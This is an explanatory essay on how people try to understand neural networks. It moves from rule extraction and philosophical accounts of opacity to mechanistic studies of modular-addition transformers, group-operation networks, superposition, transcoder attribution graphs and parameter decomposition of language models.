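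Four yes-or-no findings about a patient can combine in only 16 ways, so a table of all the network's answers would fit on half a page. If there are 30 findings, the number of combinations passes a billion, and a readable set of rules may have to simplify the network's answers. The teaching page *Understanding the data* therefore lists several criteria for extracted rules, including accuracy, how easily people can understand them, and fidelity, meaning how closely they match the network.

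Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. Suppose a network misdiagnoses 100 patients out of 1,000. A set of rules agrees with it about 950 patients and gives the correct diagnosis for the other 50. The rules have 95% fidelity and make half as many mistakes as the network, but they don't explain 50 of the network's errors, which may be what the hospital most needs to understand.

In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu (1995) claimed that rules extracted from a network explain its predictions and so let people understand it. In their experiments, the rules kept the networks' high accuracy and were comparable in number and length to those from decision trees. This shows that the rules were usable, but understanding the network also depends on where the rules and the network disagree. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) reported that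 most rule-extraction techniques still dealt with feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output.

People still use simple models as stand-ins for complex ones. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that these stand-ins represent other models, while the simplified models scientists usually build represent things in the world, such as hearts. A physician who reads rules extracted from a diagnostic network as facts about patients is therefore relying on the rules to approximate the network and on the network to approximate the patients.

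### Opaque to whom

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in 2009, while writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about the process that is relevant to knowing its results. So a network can be opaque to a physician but not to its developer, and it can become less opaque as people study it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that other writers use "opacity" for a property of the system itself, which makes it unclear whether they are all discussing the same problem.

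By Humphreys's definition, the heart-attack network is still opaque to a physician who has the ranking. The physician knows that age makes a difference but not how the network combines it with the electrocardiogram, and that combination is relevant to every diagnosis.

Humphreys also described simulations as too fast and complex for people to follow. Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed isn't the obstacle, because programmers can examine a calculation after it has finished. Size isn't always the obstacle either. One prediction from the Lake Pareloup network takes 90 multiplications, some additions and a few values of the S-shaped function, so an ecologist could work it out with a calculator.

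Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation for a prediction in a reasonable time. The fish network arguably qualifies, yet its users called it a black box. Creel explains that both can be true because following the path from one input to one output doesn't reveal how the whole model behaves. Lipton also defines decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The fish network isn't decomposable, since nobody could say what its ten hidden units stood for.

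Lipton treats both as forms of transparency. He separates transparency from explanations produced after the fact, which can be useful without revealing how a model works. The importance ranking is an after-the-fact explanation. Garson's percentages are too, even though the algorithm computes them directly from the weights, because they don't show what any weight or hidden unit does.

### Three kinds of transparency

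Creel divides transparency into three kinds, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out. For the heart-attack network, that means knowing whether it computes the additive or the interacting formula. The ranking rules out any formula in which sweating matters more than chest pain, but both of these formulas are consistent with it.

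LIME, a similar kind of explanation, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one case. A doctor might learn from it that a diagnosis of flu depended mainly on sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. The classifier itself never builds that linear model, so the list doesn't describe its actual procedure. Creel still considers the explanation a form of functional transparency for that one decision, and useful for noticing strange patterns, such as a toe injury that counts towards a diagnosis of short-sightedness.

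Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Someone could know that the network computes the interacting formula without knowing which hidden units combine age with the electrocardiogram. The ranking doesn't show this. In Creel's example of what can go wrong, cosmology researchers ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that the field had missed. Anyone who ran Garson's algorithm in both NeuralNetTools and kindling would also find that the results differ.

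Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data. If a clerk's software codes missing electrocardiograms as normal, the heart-attack network may compute its formula correctly and still send a patient home by mistake. The input ranking would not reveal the error.

Creel also puts problems with training data under this heading. Google researchers generated pictures of what an image classifier recognized as a dumbbell, and the pictures included arms. They suspected that the classifier had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A ranking of inputs can occasionally expose such a problem, but only if the suspicious item is itself an input, such as a patient's record number that ranks near the top.

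Carlos Zednik (2021), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the people instead of the system. He argues that what counts as an adequate explanation depends on a person's role, since some people need to know what a system does and why, and others need to know how it does it and where in the system a step takes place. Four people at the hospital might ask for an explanation of the same network and need different things:

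| Person | Question | What the ranking offers |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | How would the output change if this patient were younger? | The usual size of the change relative to other findings, but not its direction |
| Patient | Why did the network put me at low risk? | Nothing about this patient, because it averages over everyone |
| Developer | Which hidden units cause the errors for older patients? | Nothing |
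| Auditor | Does the network depend on a finding it shouldn't use? | A useful answer for the four inputs, but not for anything they stand in for |

An attribution for the individual case would serve the patient better, within the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. It wouldn't help the developer.

### Choosing a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin rejects after-the-fact explanations for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that an explanation computed separately from a model can't match it perfectly, because if it did, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She recommends models that people can read from the start, such as short lists of rules or simple scoring systems.

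A ranking is harder to check than the explanations Rudin criticises. An analyst can count how often a set of extracted rules disagrees with the network, but a ranking contains no diagnoses to compare with the network's. The additive formula, by contrast, could be printed on a card, and a physician could add up the points, see what each finding contributed and object if a contribution looked wrong.

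Her advice is convincing where a readable model predicts about as well as a network, which she argues is common for data whose columns have clear meanings, such as lists of findings. It is harder to follow for photographs and free text. A readable model's patterns can also be unsafe to act on. The readable pneumonia model, for example, reproduced the misleading effect of asthma.

### Weak evidence about the world

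Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. We can see from this how mild preferences could produce segregation without knowing whether the model ran on a computer or a tabletop. To learn whether they do so in real cities, researchers needed evidence about why people move, which they could not have got by examining the coins more closely.

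Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque:

- **Melanoma classifier:** this network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
- **Deep Patient:** researchers trained this model on the records of over 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing told the model little. Sullivan takes this as a sign that it partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of disease.
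- **Sexual-orientation classifier:** given five photographs of each person, this network could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and 83% of the time for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of dating-site photographs.

The same argument applies to sweating in the heart-attack network. Nurses might record it mainly when they already suspect a heart attack. Knowing the formula, the hidden units and every weight would not reveal this, but watching nurses fill in forms for a week might.

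Sullivan accepts that understanding is very limited if people know only a model's inputs and outputs. She argues that deep networks aren't in this position, partly because saliency maps can show whether a model relies on suitable features. Her reliance on saliency maps is a weak point, because some of them failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomization test, so a reassuring map may reveal little about the network.

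The melanoma case also depends on knowing something about the network. Medical evidence links cancer to the appearance of moles, but that evidence would not apply to the network if it responded instead to the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. In later work, Sullivan says that the abstract features a model relies on matter more than its inner details. Identifying those features still means finding out how the model works, at least in outline.

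### What would count as an explanation

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Claus Beisbart (2025) tries to settle the dispute by stating what it takes to understand why something happened. On his account, a person must have an explanation that is at least largely correct, accept it with good reason and be able to draw conclusions from it. An explanation also needs something that a mere prediction can lack, such as a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism.

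He considers a scientist who has trained an ordinary deep network and used it to make a prediction, but knows little about how it works inside. For the heart-attack network, the reasoning would be:

1. This patient has certain findings.
2. Whether such patients are having a heart attack depends on their findings in the way the network's function describes.
3. Therefore this patient is having a heart attack.

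The second step may be accurate for every patient in the hospital without any reference to a blocked artery. Something in the network might correspond to a blockage, but the scientist doesn't know whether anything does, and so has no explanation to accept or use.

Beisbart uses weather forecasting to separate this problem from Humphreys's. A conventional simulation may involve too many calculations for anyone to follow, but its programmers built it on the equations of fluid motion, so they know that it contains physical laws. A neural network can forecast the weather almost as well with hardly any built-in knowledge of the atmosphere, so its users don't know whether it contains such laws.

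In one apparent exception, a group trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the group had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and assumed Newton's second and third laws.

He disagrees with Sullivan about Deep Patient. Good evidence that the model tracks real patterns of disease would reduce link uncertainty, but researchers still wouldn't understand why a particular patient was ill. To get closer, he says, they should at least know which parts of the record were decisive, so an accurate attribution would be progress.

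Beisbart's climate example shows why this would be only one step. Researchers trained a random forest on global temperatures and found that it reproduced the observed warming only when they included the influence of human emissions. Beisbart accepts that such an experiment can identify a partial cause, provided the model is accurate and no cause it leaves out changes along with the input. Even then, the experiment doesn't show how emissions warm the planet.

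For the heart-attack network, the second condition is doubtful. The analyst can switch the sweating input on and off, but in the hospital, a record of sweating may come with a nurse's suspicion of a heart attack, which isn't among the inputs. The ranking also doesn't let the physician reason about slightly different cases. A physician who knew only the ranking couldn't say whether age raised or lowered the risk for an older patient with a normal electrocardiogram.

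Sullivan and Beisbart disagree largely because they set different standards for understanding. Sullivan gives a model credit for suggesting possible causes and patterns worth investigating, and Beisbart agrees that networks can do this. Her argument is strongest against the idea that seeing how a network works would by itself explain a disease. But Beisbart is right that evidence that a network predicts accurately doesn't show that it contains an explanation. He thinks we lack a description of what the network does in terms of the thing it models, such as arteries or air pressure, instead of units and connections. Researchers who reverse-engineer networks look for higher-level descriptions in the weights, but they would still need medical evidence to show whether the procedure they find is true of patients.

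## Reading the algorithm out of a small network's weights

Five years before Garson published his algorithm, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed the weights of a trained network as black and white rectangles. Geoffrey Hinton examined them to find what each hidden unit had come to represent, not to score the inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have since tried to recover the whole procedure that turns a network's inputs into its output.

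### Hinton's family trees

Hinton invented two families of twelve people, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to pick out everyone who had that relationship to that person. Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had its own input, set to 1 or 0, so the inputs didn't encode anyone's age, nationality or relatives. The people's inputs fed six hidden units, the relationships' inputs fed another six, and two more hidden layers led to the output.

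Each input stood for one person, so the 24 weights entering a hidden unit showed how that unit responded to each person. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another separated the three generations, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and a third separated the branches of the family. The training examples never mentioned nationality, generation or branch. None of the six units encoded the person's sex, probably because a word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer.

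Hinton used weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret, because a weight could then stay large only if it helped reduce the error.

Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the corresponding Italian had very similar representations. This should have let the network apply what it learned about one family to the other. Hinton had left four of the 104 facts out of training, and the network got all four right in one training run and three in another. In each of the four test cases he displayed, the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the wrong family, which fits his interpretation of the weights.

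The test covered only four facts, and Hinton showed only the weights into the first hidden layer. He suggested how later layers might combine the features (if the person is old and the relationship joins people of the same age, the answer is old), but he didn't trace this through the network or change the weights to check it.

### A transformer that adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, traced a network's whole calculation from input to output. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

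The network is a small transformer, the kind of network used in current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Here the tokens are the two numbers and an equals sign, and the network handles them in four steps:

1. **Embedding:** the network looks up a list of 128 numbers for each token and adds another list that marks the token's position.
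2. **Attention:** four "attention heads" each calculate how much weight to give to each token. They then add information from the tokens, mixed in those proportions, to the list at the equals sign.
3. **Hidden layer:** 512 ReLUs process this list, much as in the networks of earlier sections, and add their results to it.
4. **Unembedding:** a final set of weights turns the list into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest score wins.

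Larger transformers repeat the attention and hidden-layer steps many times. In the attention step, both the proportions and the information they multiply depend on the tokens. A transformer can therefore multiply one quantity calculated from its inputs by another, which an ordinary hidden layer can only approximate.

This small transformer has about 227,000 weights and biases, compared with 101 in the Lake Pareloup network. Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. Memorised answers can't explain success on unseen pairs, so the network must have learned some general procedure.

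### Numbers as waves

To find the procedure, the researchers looked at how the embedding changes as the input number goes from 0 to 112. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network used just five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency 14 completes 14 cycles as the number increases by 113.

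Let w = 2πk/113 for a frequency k. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. The attention heads and the hidden layer then combine these values according to two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c, and use a third identity to calculate its score:

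cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is 0 or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

A clock face, which adds modulo 12, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each hour is 30 degrees, and the sum is 9 + 7:

| Quantity | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 210° | −0.87 | −0.5 |
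| 9 + 7, from the identities | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |

The last row has the cosine and sine of 4 o'clock. The third identity gives the answer 4 a score of 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 a score of 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side of the clock, a score of −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the next best, which scores 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap because different wrong answers score high at each frequency. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

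### Removing and keeping frequencies

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network and measuring the effect on its loss, the error measure used in training. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024, compared with about 4.7 for random guessing among 113 answers.

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Remove everything from the scores except the five key frequencies | Falls by 70% |
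| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas that use one frequency each | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the ten combinations of hidden units that carry the cosines and sines | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | Rises to 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the others did no harm.

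These tests are much more demanding than comparing a ranking with expert opinion. The researchers predicted which small part of the network computed its answers, deleted the rest, and found that the network performed slightly better. The account is still an approximation. It leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained, and 79 hidden units don't closely fit a single-frequency formula.

The researchers also used the account to study the long wait before grokking. They took copies of the network from different stages of training, removed the five frequencies from the scores, and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, the removal raised the loss by more and more, although performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The network was gradually building the wave calculation while its memorised answers hid the progress. Weight decay then removed the memorised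 answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says researchers have demonstrated such measures of progress most completely in grokking. But they have to understand the finished network before they can construct the measure, and Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when the jump would come.

A ranking of this network's inputs would show only that both numbers matter equally. The ranking would be the same for a network that subtracted the numbers or had memorised all 12,769 answers.

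### Another way to add

Rankings can change when a network is retrained from different starting weights, and so can the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. They also trained a version with attention fixed to give the two numbers equal weight. This removes the step that multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another, but the network still learned to add perfectly, using a different algorithm that they call the Pizza.

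The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two being added. On a clock face, 9 + 7 and 1 + 3 both equal 4. The midpoint of 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 8 o'clock, and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, towards 2 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on this line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to identify which line the midpoint is on to get the sum.

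It can do so with absolute values, each of which two ReLUs can calculate, since |s| = relu(s) + relu(−s). Zhong and colleagues give a simple version that uses |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to double the midpoint's angle. For 9 + 7, this version gives the answer 4 a score of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 5. The trained networks use a more complicated approximation.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and their midpoints are so near the centre that the lines are hard to tell apart. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with all six.

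The two algorithms leave different traces in the scores:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. For each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though this network didn't use the Clock. So a formula can explain most of the variation in a network's scores and still describe the wrong procedure.

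Deleting frequencies would probably not have distinguished the algorithms either, because both rely on a few frequencies and should still work without the rest. The dependence on a − b does distinguish them, but researchers would be unlikely to look for it unless they had an alternative algorithm in mind.

Zhong and colleagues' result shows that you can infer little about the algorithm from the task and a perfect score, though it doesn't overturn the analysis of the original network, which had ordinary attention. When they gradually strengthened the attention from fixed to ordinary, the networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. Many networks used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict criterion, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some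 of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to later work to analyze in detail.

### Two accounts of the same task

Two research teams later disagreed about networks that learn a harder task, combining rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf, including leaving them as they are. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Mathematicians call a collection of operations that combine in this way a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

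Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and then multiply the matrices. Mathematicians already knew how to choose matrices for which this works, and call each choice a representation. The simplest assigns −1 to a rearrangement that takes an odd number of swaps and +1 to one that takes an even number. Two odd rearrangements give (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the combination must be even, which rules out half of the 120 answers. Another representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and distinguishes all 120. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the cosines and sines that Nanda and colleagues found.

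In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and using only that part reduced the loss by 70%. They then trained the same design from 50 different starting points. The networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. The researchers concluded that the general method is the same in every network, but that studying one network doesn't reveal the details of another.

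Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). In their account, a hidden unit detects whether the combined rearrangement has a simple property, such as moving book 2 to place 4. If it does, the unit's two inputs cancel and its output is about 0; otherwise, the unit raises the scores of all the answers that lack the property. The correct answer receives every increase, while a wrong answer misses some. The rearrangements that move book 2 to place 4 form a coset.

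In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups had described single hidden units correctly but hadn't shown exactly how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the ReLUs multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' description fits many sets of weights, including some that give wrong answers.

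A shelf of three books is enough to show how the pieces fit together in Wu and colleagues' account. Suppose the first rearrangement swaps the books in places 1 and 2, and the second then swaps those in places 2 and 3. Book 1 ends up in place 3, book 2 in place 1 and book 3 in place 2. The network gives each place a number for the halfway stage, say 0, 1 and 3. It has one hidden unit for every combination of a book and a final place, nine in all, and each unit does the following:

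1. It takes the number of the halfway place from which the second rearrangement would bring a book to this final place.
2. It subtracts the number of the halfway place to which the first rearrangement moves this book.
3. If the result is positive, it deducts it from the score of every answer that puts this book in this final place.

The deductions are:

| | Final place 1 | Final place 2 | Final place 3 |
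|---|---|---|---|
| Book 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Book 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Book 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer loses 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 points and the other five lose between 1 and 3 each, so the correct answer has the highest score. This works for any two rearrangements, as long as the halfway numbers are all different, because the two numbers match for every book under the correct answer. A wrong answer pairs the same numbers differently, so at least one difference is positive.

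With five books, the same scheme needs at least 25 hidden units. The number of units needed also explains why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' earlier work learned one representation with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the rarer one needs at least 100 hidden units.

### Judging an explanation by what it can prove

Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account by altering their networks and observing the results. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that they knew could not fit the account, and the results also seemed to support it. Such tests can expose a wrong explanation, but passing them is weaker evidence that an explanation is right.

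Wu and colleagues therefore asked whether each account could help to prove that a network is accurate. Anyone can find the exact accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, without understanding how the network works, but a good explanation should allow a proof that takes less computation. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If that limit is too small to overturn the margin, the real network must also give the correct answer.

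They tried this on 100 networks trained on the five-book task. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the program based on their own account took 0.75 seconds. That program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the 100.

In many of the networks without a guarantee, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from their account, such as missing combinations of hidden units. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all of them fit the two earlier descriptions of single units.

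The comparison isn't quite neutral, because Wu and colleagues also wrote the program for the coset account. They acknowledge that the program's guarantee may have been lower than necessary, and that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. Their success with 45 networks is harder to dismiss, because an inaccurate description of the weights could not have produced a valid guarantee so close to the true accuracy.

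### What made these networks readable

In all these studies, the researchers knew the correct output for every possible input. Nanda and colleagues could run all 12,769 pairs through their network and look for patterns in the full results. No one can run every possible photograph or sentence through a network, and there is no known formula for the number of trout in a stream.

The networks were also small, and most of their hidden units had a single function. In the modular-addition network, 433 of the 512 units responded mainly to one frequency. Units in language models often represent several features at once, a problem called superposition. Analyzing even the small network took a great deal of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say that larger models will require automated methods.

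Mathematicians had also developed Fourier analysis and group theory long before, which provided a short list of patterns to look for and exact formulas to compare with the weights. Without the idea of a representation, the 4 × 4 matrices would have looked like arbitrary numbers. Hinton had less mathematics to rely on, but he had drawn the family trees himself, so he could recognise a generation or a branch in the weights.

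## Explaining the weights of language models

A language model predicts the next token of a text, a task with no known formula, unlike addition modulo 113. Its units are also harder to interpret. Most hidden units in the modular-addition network responded mainly to one frequency, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a unit in a large language model rarely corresponds to a single clean feature. Many units respond to several unrelated properties of the text.

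Their explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features share units. This works if the features are rare, as most are in language. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, so a unit that helps represent him is nearly always free for other uses.

### Three features in two units

Elhage and colleagues studied a network that has to squeeze a list of feature values x into a smaller number of hidden units h and then recover them:

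h = Wx and x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

With three equally important and equally rare features and two hidden units, the best solution places the features at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

| Feature | Weight to hidden unit 1 | Weight to hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To recover a feature, the network multiplies each hidden value by the feature's weight for that value, adds the products and b, and applies the ReLU. In this example, b is 0 and each feature that is present has a value of 1. If only feature 1 is present, the hidden values are 1 and 0. The three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the negative ones into 0, so the network recovers the feature exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network recovers only half of each. If all three are present, their contributions to the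 hidden values cancel and the network recovers nothing.

Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present 5% of the time, independently, and always has the value 1 when present. The triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. A network in which features 1 and 2 each have their own unit, and which always outputs the average for feature 3, has an error of about 0.048, twelve times as large. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error is about 0.56, more than twice the other network's 0.25.

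Trained networks showed the same trade-off. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units on five features of varying importance. When all the features were common, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later study of the same network, gives all features equal importance and describes a middle stage in which features already overlap but the network still leaves some out.

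The triangle shows what goes wrong with single weights. Suppose a unit in the next layer should respond only to feature 2. It can do so with weights of −0.5 and 0.87 from the two hidden units, followed by a ReLU. An analyst who deletes the first of these weights changes the effect of every feature:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the next unit's sum, both weights | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
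| Effect after deleting the first weight | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

An importance score for that weight would combine three effects, one for each feature, and the analyst could not use the score to tell them apart.

A transformer's layers add to a running list of numbers, which creates a further difficulty. Elhage and colleagues point out that, as with linear hidden units, one could mix these numbers and undo the mixing later without changing any prediction. A number's position in the list therefore has no special meaning, and neither does a single weight that multiplies it.

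It is uncertain how closely the triangle resembles a real language model. Elhage and colleagues generated their data to have rare, well-defined features, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. They also consider three definitions of a feature but do not commit to one. But researchers who want to explain a language model have to deal with units that respond to several things at once, and they have tried three main approaches.

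### Attribution graphs

The first is to find features and trace how they affect one another. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, described this method in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to simple behaviours of a language model with 18 layers. It has four steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's hidden layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has many more units than the layers it replaces, but training pushes it to imitate them with only a few active at a time, in the hope that each will stand for one feature.
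2. Run a prompt through the model and record which features are active. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into separate "error nodes".
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and on the scores for the next token.
4. Draw the effects as a graph, then set a feature to a different value and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

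*circuit-tracer*, a free software package, carries out the last three steps with pretrained transcoders. The third step resembles input attribution, but it also assigns credit to features inside the network. An attribution for "The princess lost" might show that "princess" raises the score of "her". A graph could also show that the effect passes through a feature for women.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described the graphs these tools produce as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output. Each graph covers only one prompt, and changing a feature tests only the part of the graph that the change affects.

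A deeper problem is that the transcoder is a different network from the one it replaces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all the hidden layers of a small language model with transcoders trained together to reproduce the model's final predictions. The model's loss rose by as little as 0.32 when each transcoder received the slightly wrong outputs of the earlier ones, as in training, but by 1.6 to 2.2 when each received the correct values from the original model. Better inputs made the predictions worse, so the transcoders must have learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying the layers.

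Researchers usually train transcoders to imitate each layer separately, which avoids this fault. Bushnaq and colleagues found a different fault in these transcoders. When they enlarged one from about 4,000 features to about 32,000, 57% of the features in the smaller version had more than one match in the larger one. For example, a feature for brackets might split into one for brackets in mathematics and another for brackets in code. The features in a graph therefore depend partly on how many features the researchers allowed. Both results come from a team with a competing method, though the team also reports tests in which transcoders did better than its own method.

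### Splitting the weights into components

The competing method, parameter decomposition, splits the model's own weights into components that each do a separate job. A weight of 0.7 might be the sum of 0.9 from one component and −0.2 from another.

Braun and colleagues' original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), was expensive because each component was as large as the whole network. A second version by Bushnaq and others, stochastic parameter decomposition (2025), used much smaller pieces. Both teams worked mainly on toy networks, where they could check the components against mechanisms they already knew. The 2026 version, VPD, is the first that its developers have applied to a full language model. It writes each weight matrix as

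W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where each piece u_c v_cᵀ responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes its result in one direction, u_c. There can be more pieces than rows or columns, as superposition requires. Δ is whatever the pieces leave over. Training works as follows:

1. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, as a number g_c from 0 to 1.
2. The program multiplies each piece by g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, and one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.
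3. It sometimes chooses the values of r_c at random and sometimes searches for the values that do the most damage to the predictions.
4. It adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates to keep the predictions close to the original ones with as little total importance as possible. Other penalties discourage pieces that are important for many tokens and keep Δ small.

In the triangle network, the weights that recover the features split into three pieces, one for each feature. If only feature 1 is present, the other two pieces each contribute −0.5 to their own sums, and the ReLU removes both. Shrinking either or both by any amount doesn't change the output, so only the first piece is important for this input.

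The third step deals with pairs of hidden units that cancel each other out, which also caused errors in Garson's algorithm. VPD counts both units as important because removing only one ruins the prediction, even though removing both changes nothing. This step also rules out a useless decomposition with one invented piece for every training text. Each piece could reproduce the right prediction for its own text, but the prediction would go wrong when the program left some of the other pieces partly switched on.

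Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out the weights that turn tokens into numbers and back. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and on average 205 of them were important for any one token. The researchers then checked how well altered versions of the model predicted new text. For scale, they also worked out how much of its training the original model had needed to do equally well:

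| Version | Loss | Share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

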